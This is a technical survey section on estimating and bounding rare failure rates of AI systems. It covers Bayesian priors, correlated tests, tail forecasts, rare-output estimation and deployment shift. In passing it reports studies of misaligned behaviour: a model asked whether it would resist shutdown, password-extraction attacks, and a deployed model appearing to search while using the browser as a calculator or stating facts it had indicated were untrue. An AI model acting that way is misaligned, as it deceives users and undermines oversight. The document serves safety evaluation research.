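A sizeable P₀ is hard to justify for the assistant itself. A language model that samples its words could produce a very wide range of answers to almost any request, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* rules out such an assumption for self-driving cars because they rely on imperfect machine learning. A developer might justify a sizeable P₀ for a small conventional program around the assistant, such as one that blocks every command to delete files outside a given folder. The claim would then cover only the failures that this program can prevent.

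Strigini and Povyakalo show that the probability of perfection can be replaced with the probability of a very low failure rate, provided the expected number of failures over the deployment is far below one. A system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per demand has a 99% chance of surviving a million demands, which is close to the certainty of a perfect system. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, the chance is only 37%.

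### Where the prior confidence comes from

The theorems establish what follows from θ, but not how to choose it. For the car, the choice between 0.1 and 0.9 changes the required distance by more than 400 million miles. A sceptic could say that conservative Bayesian inference moves the unjustified assumption from the shape of the prior to a single number, θ.

To judge how much this matters, we can reverse the calculation and work out how confident the developer must already be. The table gives the prior confidence in a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁵ needed for 95% confidence in various limits after 10,000 failure-free demands.

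| Limit on the failure rate | Prior confidence needed in 10⁻⁵ or better |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.1% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 51% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 89% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.5% |

For a limit of 10⁻³, the test provides nearly all the evidence needed, so even someone who strongly doubted the claim beforehand should accept it. For a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the developer has to be almost 95% confident in the claim before the test starts. The calculation doesn't establish whether that confidence is reasonable, but a regulator can see from it that the developer's prior confidence is the claim to challenge.

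Zhao and colleagues suggest taking θ from history. The assessor would estimate what fraction of similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to have no safety faults during long operation, and then lower it to allow for doubts about the data. Zhao and colleagues would base most of the confidence on safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as a mechanism that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means.

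Strigini and Povyakalo point out two difficulties with historical evidence. The new product may differ from its predecessors in some way that matters, and nobody can be certain that the predecessors were as good as they seemed. To show with 95% confidence that one earlier assistant had a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁵, a developer would need about 300,000 demands without a failure. A widely used assistant could receive that many in a day, but the evidence would count only if someone reliably checked the answers. Similarity between versions is harder to establish, because a new training run can change behaviour in ways its designers did not intend.

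Steady improvement from version to version is not enough to justify prior confidence either. Zhao and colleagues discuss the falling rate at which human safety drivers have to take over from self-driving cars. The rate can fall overall even if some updates make the car worse, and a forecast based on the trend will not reveal this until the next failure. They would accept such a forecast as a source of prior confidence only if the forecasting model's earlier predictions at the same high level of confidence had usually proved correct, and few models have passed that check.

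The evidence for a high θ is weak for a learned system without a verifiable safety mechanism. An assessor may have to use a value like 0.1, and the method then requires more testing than an ordinary confidence bound does.

### Doubts about independent tests

All these results assume that the demands are independent. An assessor who doubts this can include the doubt in the calculation. Salako and Zhao do so with their second parameter, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If this probability is 1, every demand has the same outcome. A system with a failure rate just above 10⁻⁴ then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length and a 0.01% chance of failing every demand.

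This possibility makes a very long failure-free test ambiguous. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ and assigns a 1% probability to failures being positively correlated. The worst prior puts the 90% at a rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ with independent failures, and the 1% just above the limit of 10⁻⁴ with perfectly correlated failures. The table gives the lowest confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴.

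| Clean demands | Independence certain | 1% doubt about independence | 1% doubt, and the 90% refers to a system without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 300,000 | nearly 100% | 82% | 98.9% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.4% | 98.9% |

In the third column, confidence rises to about 98% and then collapses. A good but imperfect system with independent failures should fail about ten times in a million demands. If no failures are seen, the remaining explanation is that the test could not have revealed one. Salako and Zhao prove that, with a continuous prior for the failure rate, the lowest confidence always eventually falls towards zero if the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation. They suggest that one possible cause is a checker that missed the failures.

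The last column shows how *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* resolves the problem for systems that may have no faults. A perfect system passes every test, so a long clean record no longer counts against the good explanation. The paper also finds that an assessor can sometimes be more confident after a few failures than after none, because isolated failures are evidence that the test can detect failures and that failures do not all occur together.

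For the assistant's 10,000 demands, a doubt of 1% hardly changes the answer. The doubt becomes important if the developer tries to reach very low failure rates by generating millions of similar test prompts. It then makes sense to check the prompts and the grader before adding more prompts. Salako and Zhao's model also cannot represent a system whose failure rate changes over time, for instance after an update.

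### One failure rate for many conditions

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects to using a single failure rate. He argues that a mile on a quiet motorway and a mile in city traffic carry different risks, so a record of accident-free miles means little unless the assessor knows where the car was driven. His model gives each operating condition its own failure rate, and treats both these rates and the share of driving in each condition as uncertain. The overall rate is the average of the separate rates, weighted by those shares.

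In examples he calls contrived, accident-free driving can make the predicted accident rate higher than it was before the test, and higher than the prediction from conservative Bayesian inference. The same could happen with the assistant. Suppose the developer believes that it fails on one in a million ordinary questions and one in 10,000 long coding tasks, and expects 1% of demands to be coding tasks. The overall rate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If 10% of the test sample turns out to be coding tasks, and the developer concludes that deployment will have the same share, the predicted rate rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A thousand coding tasks without a failure would barely lower the estimate of one in 10,000, so the predicted rate would be more than five times higher after a test with no failures.

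Conservative Bayesian inference protects only against the priors in the assessor's set. If every prior in the set assumes a single unchanging failure rate, even the worst of them can be too optimistic when the mix of conditions shifts. The usual defence is that a random sample from the deployment distribution contains the conditions in the right proportions, so the single rate is the correct average. Popov answers that this similarity between the sample and deployment is a strong assumption, difficult to justify and even harder to enforce.

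His alternative requires a complete prior for the rate in every condition and another for the shares, and it assumes for simplicity that learning about one condition reveals nothing about the others. Conservative Bayesian inference was designed to avoid such detailed beliefs. A developer who knows that some tasks are much riskier than others could reasonably combine the two approaches by testing the risky tasks separately and stating a limited belief about each group.

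### Harm bounds over plausible theories

Worst-case reasoning over a limited set can also guide a system while it is running. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. The estimate is based on many theories about how the world works, each with its own probability of harm. The guardrail uses the highest of these probabilities among the theories that remain plausible given the data, because averaging could hide a serious danger that only one theory predicts.

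The difficulty is deciding how much posterior weight a theory needs to count as plausible. Suppose one of the theories is true and started with prior weight w. Its posterior weight after some data is w divided by

the average, over the prior, of (chance of the data under a theory) / (chance of the data under the true theory).

This average starts at 1, is never negative and does not grow in expectation as data arrive from the true theory. A quantity with these properties has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With at least 95% probability, the posterior weight of the true theory therefore never falls below w/20. If the guardrail keeps every theory above that threshold, it will almost always keep the true theory, and the worst-case probability of harm will then be at least as high as the true probability.

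Suppose the theories about the assistant's failure rate are the five powers of ten from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁷, each with a prior weight of 20%, so the threshold is 1%. After 10,000 clean demands, the posterior weight of 10⁻³ is about 0.001% and the weight of 10⁻⁴ is about 11%. The guardrail therefore discards only 10⁻³ and reports a bound of 10⁻⁴. If the true rate is one of the five, the chance that the bound is ever too low is at most 5%, however long the guardrail runs. This is a pre-test guarantee, like a confidence bound, but it covers the whole period of use instead of a single test.

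The guardrail's bound depends on the true theory having some prior weight. If the assistant's true failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which isn't on the list, the assistant passes the test 13.5% of the time, and the bound is then half the true rate. More data won't correct the error, because the posterior settles on 10⁻⁴, the nearest rate on the list. A developer can reduce this problem for a failure rate by listing many more values. For an agent acting in the world, the list would have to include a correct account of how its actions cause harm. The smaller the prior weight of that account, the more theories the guardrail has to keep and the more harmless actions it will block.

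## Forecasting rare failures from the highest evaluation scores

The bounds and priors described so far use only whether the assistant failed on each test demand. They treat ten thousand passes the same whether the assistant never came close to failing or came close hundreds of times. A developer who can measure how close it came may be able to forecast failures that the test was too short to contain, but must assume something about the shape of the risks beyond the test.

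### A graded risk for every prompt

Jones and colleagues grade each prompt by its *elicitation probability* q, the chance that a single sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The failure rate p is the average of q over the prompts that users send.

If the developer cares about one exact answer, they can compute q from the model's word probabilities in a single pass, even when q is one in a billion. If many different answers would count as failures, the developer has to sample repeatedly from each prompt and count the failures, which takes far more computation.

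Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from these probabilities: the worst-query risk, which is the highest q among the prompts in a deployment; the share of prompts whose q exceeds a chosen threshold; and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once. This last quantity can be high even if no single prompt is especially risky.

### Extending a straight line

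Suppose the developer measures q for all 10,000 test prompts. The highest value is 10⁻⁶ and the tenth highest is 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the test was almost certain to produce no failures. The forecast for deployment takes four steps.

1. Convert each q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), using natural logarithms. The score rises with q. Here the highest score is −2.63 and the tenth highest is −2.83.
2. Give each of the top ten scores a rank. The highest of 10,000 scores stands for the level that one prompt in 10,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest for the level that one in 1,000 exceeds.
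3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares. S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and the slope a is negative.
4. Set S(ψ) to 1/n for a deployment of n prompts. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through q = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

If the ten scores lie exactly on a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the score by 0.20. Deployment has a hundred times as many prompts as the test, so the forecast score is −2.22, which corresponds to a q of 10⁻⁴. The developer should expect the worst prompt in deployment to be a hundred times riskier than the worst one in the test.

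The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values approach one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. In the tail of one of these, the Gumbel shape, log S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this shape partly by analogy with the way a language model's loss improves during training, since drawing more prompts and keeping the worst resembles extra steps of optimization. This gives a reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it fits. For example, the largest values of a normal distribution approach the Gumbel shape, but the distribution's tail keeps bending at any practical sample size.

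### How accurate the forecasts were

For their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and generated 100,000 prompts for each, designed to extract harmful information. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten test results, with fitting a log-normal curve to all of them.

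They also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each, including one about whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
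| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better than the log-normal curve in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the worst-query risk for misuse were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average to bring the average error up to 1.7. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

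The small error for the worst misaligned choice overstates how well the method forecasts rare failures, because many system prompts already produced that choice in the test. When no prompt had produced it more than half the time, the error was 0.19.

Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counting any answer that contained a key term. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. In some cases, a deployment prompt succeeded more than half the time although no test prompt had. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

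These deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but checking this would require running that many.

### Why the forecasts are usually too high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, work out where the errors come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for smooth tails, the forecast score minus the highest score in deployment is

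rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The *rank term* is present even if the tail is straight. Here, one unit is the rise in score from having e (about 2.7) times as many prompts. With a straight tail, the highest of m scores averages 0.58 units above the level that one prompt in m exceeds, while the tenth highest averages only 0.05 units above the level that ten in m exceed. A line through the top ten scores is therefore too steep. Fitting the line to predict ranks from scores, then using it to predict scores from ranks, makes it steeper still.

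With ten scores, the average forecast is 0.79 units too high for a deployment ten times as long as the test, 1.53 units too high for a hundred times and 2.26 units too high for a thousand times. Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed these figures with a million simulated tests for each ratio. For the assistant, whose unit is 0.088, the average forecast corresponds to a q of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, whereas the worst prompt in deployment would typically have a q of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Jones and colleagues had also found that their forecasts were slightly too high, and more so over longer ranges, when they used them to choose between two models for generating attacks.

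Even if forecasts err on the safe side on average, a single forecast may not, because forecasts vary by chance from test to test. The *curvature term* can also offset this average error. The forecast overshoots further if the tail thins out faster than a straight line, and falls short if the tail thins out more slowly.

Forecast errors vary widely between real scores. Schwarzer and Niekum scored several hundred thousand prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and used samples of 5,000 to make forecasts for samples of 50,000. The average forecast was 2.5 units too high for a toxicity rating but 0.7 units too low for a measure of how improbable a text was under the model. They attribute the largest overestimates to scores that have a maximum, because the fitted line continues past it.

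### A kind of prompt missing from the test

The *occupancy term* produces the dangerous errors. Suppose a share ε of prompts belongs to a separate, high-risk kind. The earlier formula for passing a test and then failing, with ε in place of the failure rate, gives the chance that the test includes none of these prompts but deployment includes at least one. If one prompt in 100,000 is high-risk, that chance is 90.5% for the assistant's test and deployment. When this happens, the top ten scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low by the gap between the worst high-risk prompt and the worst ordinary one, minus any overestimate from the other terms.

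Comparing past forecasts with past outcomes can correct a steady bias, but not the error caused by a high-risk kind of input that the ordinary scores don't reveal. Two models with the same ordinary scores get the same forecast and the same correction, even if only one of them has such inputs.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

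Without a further restriction, training often made the model predictable by making it worse. In one example, a model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast chance of a leak on its worst prompt was 35%, and the true chance was 93%. After training, these were 97.8% and 98.3%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk.

The main password experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, and 40 passwords, with seven held out for evaluation in each run. Each forecast extrapolated from a test set of 44 prompts to a deployment set of 891. About one prompt in 300 ended in a string that an optimization program had tuned to extract the password, so a test set contained 0.14 such prompts on average and a deployment set about three.

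The other experiment trained a small network to cross an 8 × 8 grid in at most ten moves. About one layout in 650 was dense with traps and the rest had none, so a test of 96 layouts usually included no layouts with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 usually included at least one. The risk score was the *regret*, which is how much less reward the network earned than it would have on the best possible route.

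Schwarzer and Niekum compared their method with ordinary training aimed directly at reducing the risk, and with a correction fitted to earlier forecasts. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error for the worst case fell.

| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | under 20 | 6 |
| Ordinary risk training | under 20 | 15 |
| Ordinary risk training plus correction | under 20 | 26 |
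| Training for predictable tails | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictable tails plus correction | about 75 | 52 |

In the grid, training for predictable tails also reduced the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training. In the password game, both kinds of training cut the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, from roughly 7%. At that level, a more precise forecast has little practical use. More importantly, training for predictable tails changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much as ordinary training did, by a standard measure of the difference between the model's word probabilities before and after training.

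Forecasting improved much less for a model with 8 billion parameters, where the squared error fell by a factor of only about 1.4 over three runs. In both experiments, the training pool also contained examples of the rare, dangerous kind of prompt. A developer who has never seen that kind of prompt cannot include it in the pool.

### Estimating the probability of one rare output

Another approach estimates the probability of a specified output without waiting for it to appear. Wu and Hilton set up the problem that later researchers have adopted in 2024, as part of the Alignment Research Center's programme on rare outputs. The model always chooses its most probable next token (a word or part of one), and the task is to estimate how often a random input from a stated distribution makes it choose a particular token. To find the true answers, they ran small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs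 from each of eight distributions.

*Importance sampling*, one of their approaches, searches for inputs that produce the token and then weights each by how likely it was to occur naturally. If the search finds no such inputs, the estimate is zero.

Their *quadratic logit decomposition* avoids this by working with *activations*, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. It splits each activation into a component that points toward the target token and a remainder, then pairs every component with every remainder. Ten thousand ordinary inputs give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the real inputs did. The method treats the component and the remainder as independent, and Parulekar and Liu find that it overestimates the token's probability, most of all for the rarest tokens.

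Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If one activation in ten reaches a first threshold, and one in ten of those reaches the next, an event that takes six such steps has a probability of one in a million. At each step, the program discards the activations furthest from producing the token, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly at random. It judges which moves are plausible using a distribution fitted to the activations, with heavier tails than the normal. On tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, their estimates centre more closely on the truth but vary more from token to token. They trace some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails, so this method also depends on an assumption about tails.

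*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often sampled answers to a fixed prompt fail, which is the prompt's elicitation probability. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group similar unfinished ones. It copies answers in small groups and drops some from large groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail. It is correct on average for any choice of groups, but poorly chosen groups make it vary more between runs.

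In one of their tests, a small story-writing model continued a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With 14,336 ordinary samples, about 84% of runs would contain no toxic story and so give an estimate of zero. When groups were based first on the model's activations and later on a toxicity score, only 3% to 9% of runs gave zero, compared with 91% for random groups. The best version performed only about as well as twice as many ordinary samples, and its estimates still varied between runs by more than the probability itself. Several averages came within 5% of the reference value, but that value comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million samples, so the match is weak evidence of precision.

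The method has a clearer advantage if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their samples, estimates from the activation-based groups were within about 2% of the reference at the lowest threshold. Two other methods, which steer the model toward the original kind of failure, gave estimates about 60% too low because they had rarely sampled stories that counted as failures only under the lower threshold.

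### Scoring estimates when underestimates cost more

As noted earlier, the ranking of such methods depends on the loss. Wu and Hilton used one that becomes infinite when the estimate is zero. They avoided this by first adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate r, it is

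∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from q to r.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. Raising α puts more weight on small values of t, which increases the loss for underestimates. Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α−2) before averaging over many events, so that a tenfold error adds about the same loss for a probability of 10⁻⁹ as for one of 10⁻⁵.

The table shows the effect of α when ε is negligible. The last column gives the best single estimate for an assessor who considers 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ equally likely.

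| α | Cost of a tenfold underestimate relative to a tenfold overestimate | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2.5 | 22 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

Without the multiplier, the best estimate would be the plain average, 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, for every α. The multiplier shifts this estimate by changing how much each possible true value counts. At α = 2 the multiplier equals 1, so the assessor should report the plain average even though the penalty for underestimates is nearly five times as large.

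With α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method does better than the quadratic decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the quadratic decomposition does better on all three because it tends to overestimate. It does so because it treats dependent quantities as independent, which would not necessarily lead to overestimates in another model, so a developer who wants a safety margin would do better to add one deliberately.

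### Assumptions in place of a prior

None of these methods asks the developer for a prior over the failure rate. Each relies on something else.

| Method | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Line through the top ten scores | The tail stays straight beyond the test, and the test includes every important kind of high-risk prompt |
| Importance sampling | The search finds the inputs that account for most of the probability |
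| Quadratic logit decomposition | The two parts of an activation vary independently |
| Splitting into steps (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations follow the fitted distribution, including in its tails |
| Weighted groups (Liu and colleagues) | The chosen prompts are the ones that matter, and a program can recognize a failure |

Two imaginary assistants show how much can depend on the first row. The ordinary assistant has the straight tail from the worked example. One prompt in 100 has a q above 10⁻⁹, one in 10,000 has a q above 10⁻⁶, and one in a million has a q above 10⁻⁴. Its average failure rate over all prompts is about 10⁻⁹. The flawed assistant is identical except that one prompt in 100,000, chosen at random, makes it fail 99% of the time.

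| | Ordinary assistant | Flawed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 10,000 test prompts include no special one | 100% | 90.5% |
| Average forecast of the highest q in deployment, if they include none | 0.00048 | 0.00048 |
| Typical highest q in deployment | 0.00016 | 0.99 |
| Expected failures in 1,000,000 demands | 0.001 | 10 |

If the test includes no special prompt, the flawed assistant's scores have exactly the same distribution as the ordinary assistant's, so no analysis of the scores could tell the two apart, even though the flawed one will fail about 10,000 times as often. The developer would need about 300,000 test prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one special prompt, which is as many as the rule of three requires for a bound of 10⁻⁵. Graded scores therefore do not reduce the testing needed to detect this kind of failure. They help when the dangerous prompts lie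 at the far end of a continuous range of near misses. A developer who is unwilling to assume this can claim only the exact bound of 0.0003.

Evidence for the assumption must come from a source other than the scores. An optimization program or a red team could search for prompts that cause failures. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can find prompts too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss real failures if it covers the wrong prompts or stops too early.

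## When deployment differs from the test

The bound of 0.0003 holds only if users send the same mix of demands as the test. A developer who cannot predict the mix can take the worst case over all mixes that might arise, but the result is useful only if something limits how much the mixes can vary.

### How far the mix can shift

Sort all possible demands into kinds, narrow enough that the assistant is equally likely to fail on any demand of the same kind. Let tₖ be the share of kind k in the test distribution, dₖ its share in deployment, and fₖ the chance that the assistant fails on it. The test failure rate is then Σ tₖfₖ and the deployment failure rate is Σ dₖfₖ. Suppose that no kind is more than B times as common in deployment as in the test, so that dₖ ≤ Btₖ for every k. Then

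Σ dₖfₖ ≤ B Σ tₖfₖ,

which means that the deployment failure rate is at most B times the test failure rate.

The developer doesn't need to know which kinds of demand cause failures. Whenever 0.0003 is a correct bound on the test rate, 0.0003B is a correct bound on the deployment rate, so the deployment bound also has at least 95% coverage. With B = 2, the bound allows an average of 600 failures over the million demands of deployment, and with B = 10 it allows 3,000. To get a deployment bound of 0.0003 when B is 10, the developer would need a failure-free test ten times as long.

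In the worst case, every failure comes from kinds of demand that become B times as common, and the failure rate also rises by a factor of B. Usually the increase is smaller. In the earlier example, risky coding tasks rose from 1% of demands to 10%, so B is 10, but the failure rate rises only about 5.5 times because half of the original rate came from ordinary questions.

If nothing limits B, the bound on the deployment failure rate is 1, however long the test, because users might send only a kind of demand that the test never included, and the assistant might fail on all of them. A developer can sometimes argue that new kinds of demand will make up at most a small share s of deployment and that the rest will match the test. The bound is then s + (1 − s) × 0.0003. If s is 0.1%, the bound is about 1,300 failures per million demands. If s is 1%, it is about 10,300, with 10,000 of those from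 the new kinds.

### The worst group of a given size

The inequality also limits the failure rate for any one group of users. If a group sends a share α of all demands in the test, its demands would be 1/α times as common in a deployment that served only that group. B would then be 1/α, so the group's failure rate could be at most 0.0003/α.

| Group's share of demands | Average number of its demands in the test | Highest failure rate the bound allows |
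|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 30% |
| 0.03% or less | 3 or fewer | 100% (no guarantee) |

A developer who chose a 1% group in advance and looked only at its 100 or so clean demands would get almost the same bound, because three divided by 100 is also 3%. But that calculation covers only one group, and a developer who repeated it for many groups should expect some of the bounds to be too low. With 95% confidence, the figures in the table hold for every group at once, including groups nobody has thought of.

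They are also very pessimistic, since they allow for a group made up of exactly the demands on which the assistant fails. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the assessor define groups by chosen attributes, such as a patient's age and race. If μ(z) is the expected loss for cases with attributes z, the worst group of size α contains the cases with the highest μ. Its average loss is

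min over η of [η + (1/α) × the average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0)],

where the best η is the cut-off that a share α of cases exceeds. If the attributes include the outcome itself, this gives the figures in the table. With coarser attributes, such as language and type of task, the worst group is usually less extreme.

An assessor cannot observe μ directly, because each case gives one loss, not an average. Li, Namkoong and Xia train a model on part of the data to predict the loss from the attributes. They use its predictions to find the worst group in the remaining data, then correct the estimate by the average gap between actual and predicted losses in that group. Their bounds on the estimation error grow in proportion to 1/α, so small groups need much more data.

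A test of the method covered 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, whose correct dose can vary tenfold between people. Four models for predicting the dose performed about equally well on average, and a simple linear regression did about as well as the others even for the worst 5% of patients. In that group, however, prediction losses were up to six times the average.

In a second experiment, such an estimate was a better guide than average loss to which classifier would do best on later data. Four image classifiers sorted satellite photographs into 62 types of land use, and all four were about 60% accurate on photographs from 2013 or earlier. One had the lowest average loss, but another, built on a model called CLIP, did best on the worst groups. On photographs from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based classifier was 56% accurate and the others were 51% to 53% accurate. On those from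 Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate and the others were 31% to 33% accurate.

The classifier with the best worst-case estimate therefore also did best on later data. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since there were only four classifiers and earlier research had already found CLIP models unusually robust. The estimate also ranked the classifiers but did not bound how badly they would do, and even the best lost five percentage points.

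The method gives no useful estimate after a test with no failures. If every loss is zero, the fitted model predicts zero loss for everyone, so the estimate for the worst group is also zero. The developer then has to use the table or find a graded measure of how close the assistant came to failing.

### From one city to another

An assessor may be unable to state a value for B but still have good reason to think that deployment will be no harder than the test. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much such a belief helps in assessing a self-driving car that is about to move from one city to another. As in their single-city example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's death rate in the old city is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car will be at least as safe as a human driver in the new city.

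In the old city, supporting the same claim takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, those miles count in full and the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is only 99% confident, the car still has to drive about 19 million miles in the new city. At 80% confidence, it has to drive about 177 million miles by the paper's formula, though the paper reports the figure as around 170 million.

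The last figure is more than twice what the old city required. The assessor's 90% confidence applies only to the old city, and all that connects it to the new one is the belief that the new city is no more dangerous. With 80% confidence in that belief, the worst prior contains three possibilities:

- a 70% chance that the car is very safe in both cities, with a death rate a hundredth of the human one
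- a 10% chance that it is slightly worse than a human driver in both
- a 20% chance that it is almost perfect in the old city and slightly worse than a human driver in the new one

Failure-free miles in the old city are evidence against the car being dangerous in both cities, but not against it being dangerous only in the new one. The table applies the formula to other distances.

| Miles without a death in the old city | Miles needed in the new city, 99% confidence | Miles needed in the new city, 80% confidence |
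|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 1 billion | 0 | 167 million |
| 20 billion | 59 million | 359 million |
| 100 billion | 867 million | 1.17 billion |

More miles without a death in the old city at first strengthen the case that the car is safe in the new city, but eventually weaken it. A car with a hundredth of the human death rate would cause about two deaths in 20 billion miles, so a record with none suggests an even safer car. Under the worst prior, the only car that safe in the old city is the one dangerous in the new city. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case, which arises because the assessor's beliefs do not rule out a car that is almost perfect in one city and bad in another.

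The formula also applies to the assistant, with the test in place of the old city and deployment in place of the new one. For a developer who began 90% confident in a rate of at most 10⁻⁵, the clean test supported at least 95.7% confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁴. That figure still holds in deployment if the developer is certain that deployment is no harder than the test. It drops to 94.5% if the developer is 99% sure of this and to 73% if the developer is 80% sure. At 80%, no clean test, however long, can raise the confidence above 78%, so further evidence has to come from deployment itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on collecting this evidence in stages, with a limited deployment that expands as safe operation improves the conservative predictions.

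Another remedy is to state a separate belief about the new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident in a low failure rate for each season and 90% confident that summer is no worse. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. These figures may be too favourable. For 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, they report a lowest possible confidence of 84.4% that the failure rate is at most 10⁻³, but a prior that puts 80% on a summer rate of 10⁻⁴ and 20% just above 10⁻³ fits the stated beliefs and gives only 82.7%.

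### Forecasts compared with real traffic

Researchers can measure how much ordinary use changes between test and deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI compared forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates it later measured in ChatGPT traffic. The study covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before they looked at the outcomes.

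Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate, and forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation reflects large and lasting differences between behaviours, some of which are hundreds of times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model did about as well overall. The forecasts were more useful when rates changed. Across the models, they correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

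Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

| Behaviour | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Measured per 100,000 replies | Measured rate relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |
| Support for extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times |
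| Stating facts it had indicated were untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 times |

Multiplying every forecast by five would have covered 19 of the 20 behaviours, but nobody could have known beforehand that five was the right factor.

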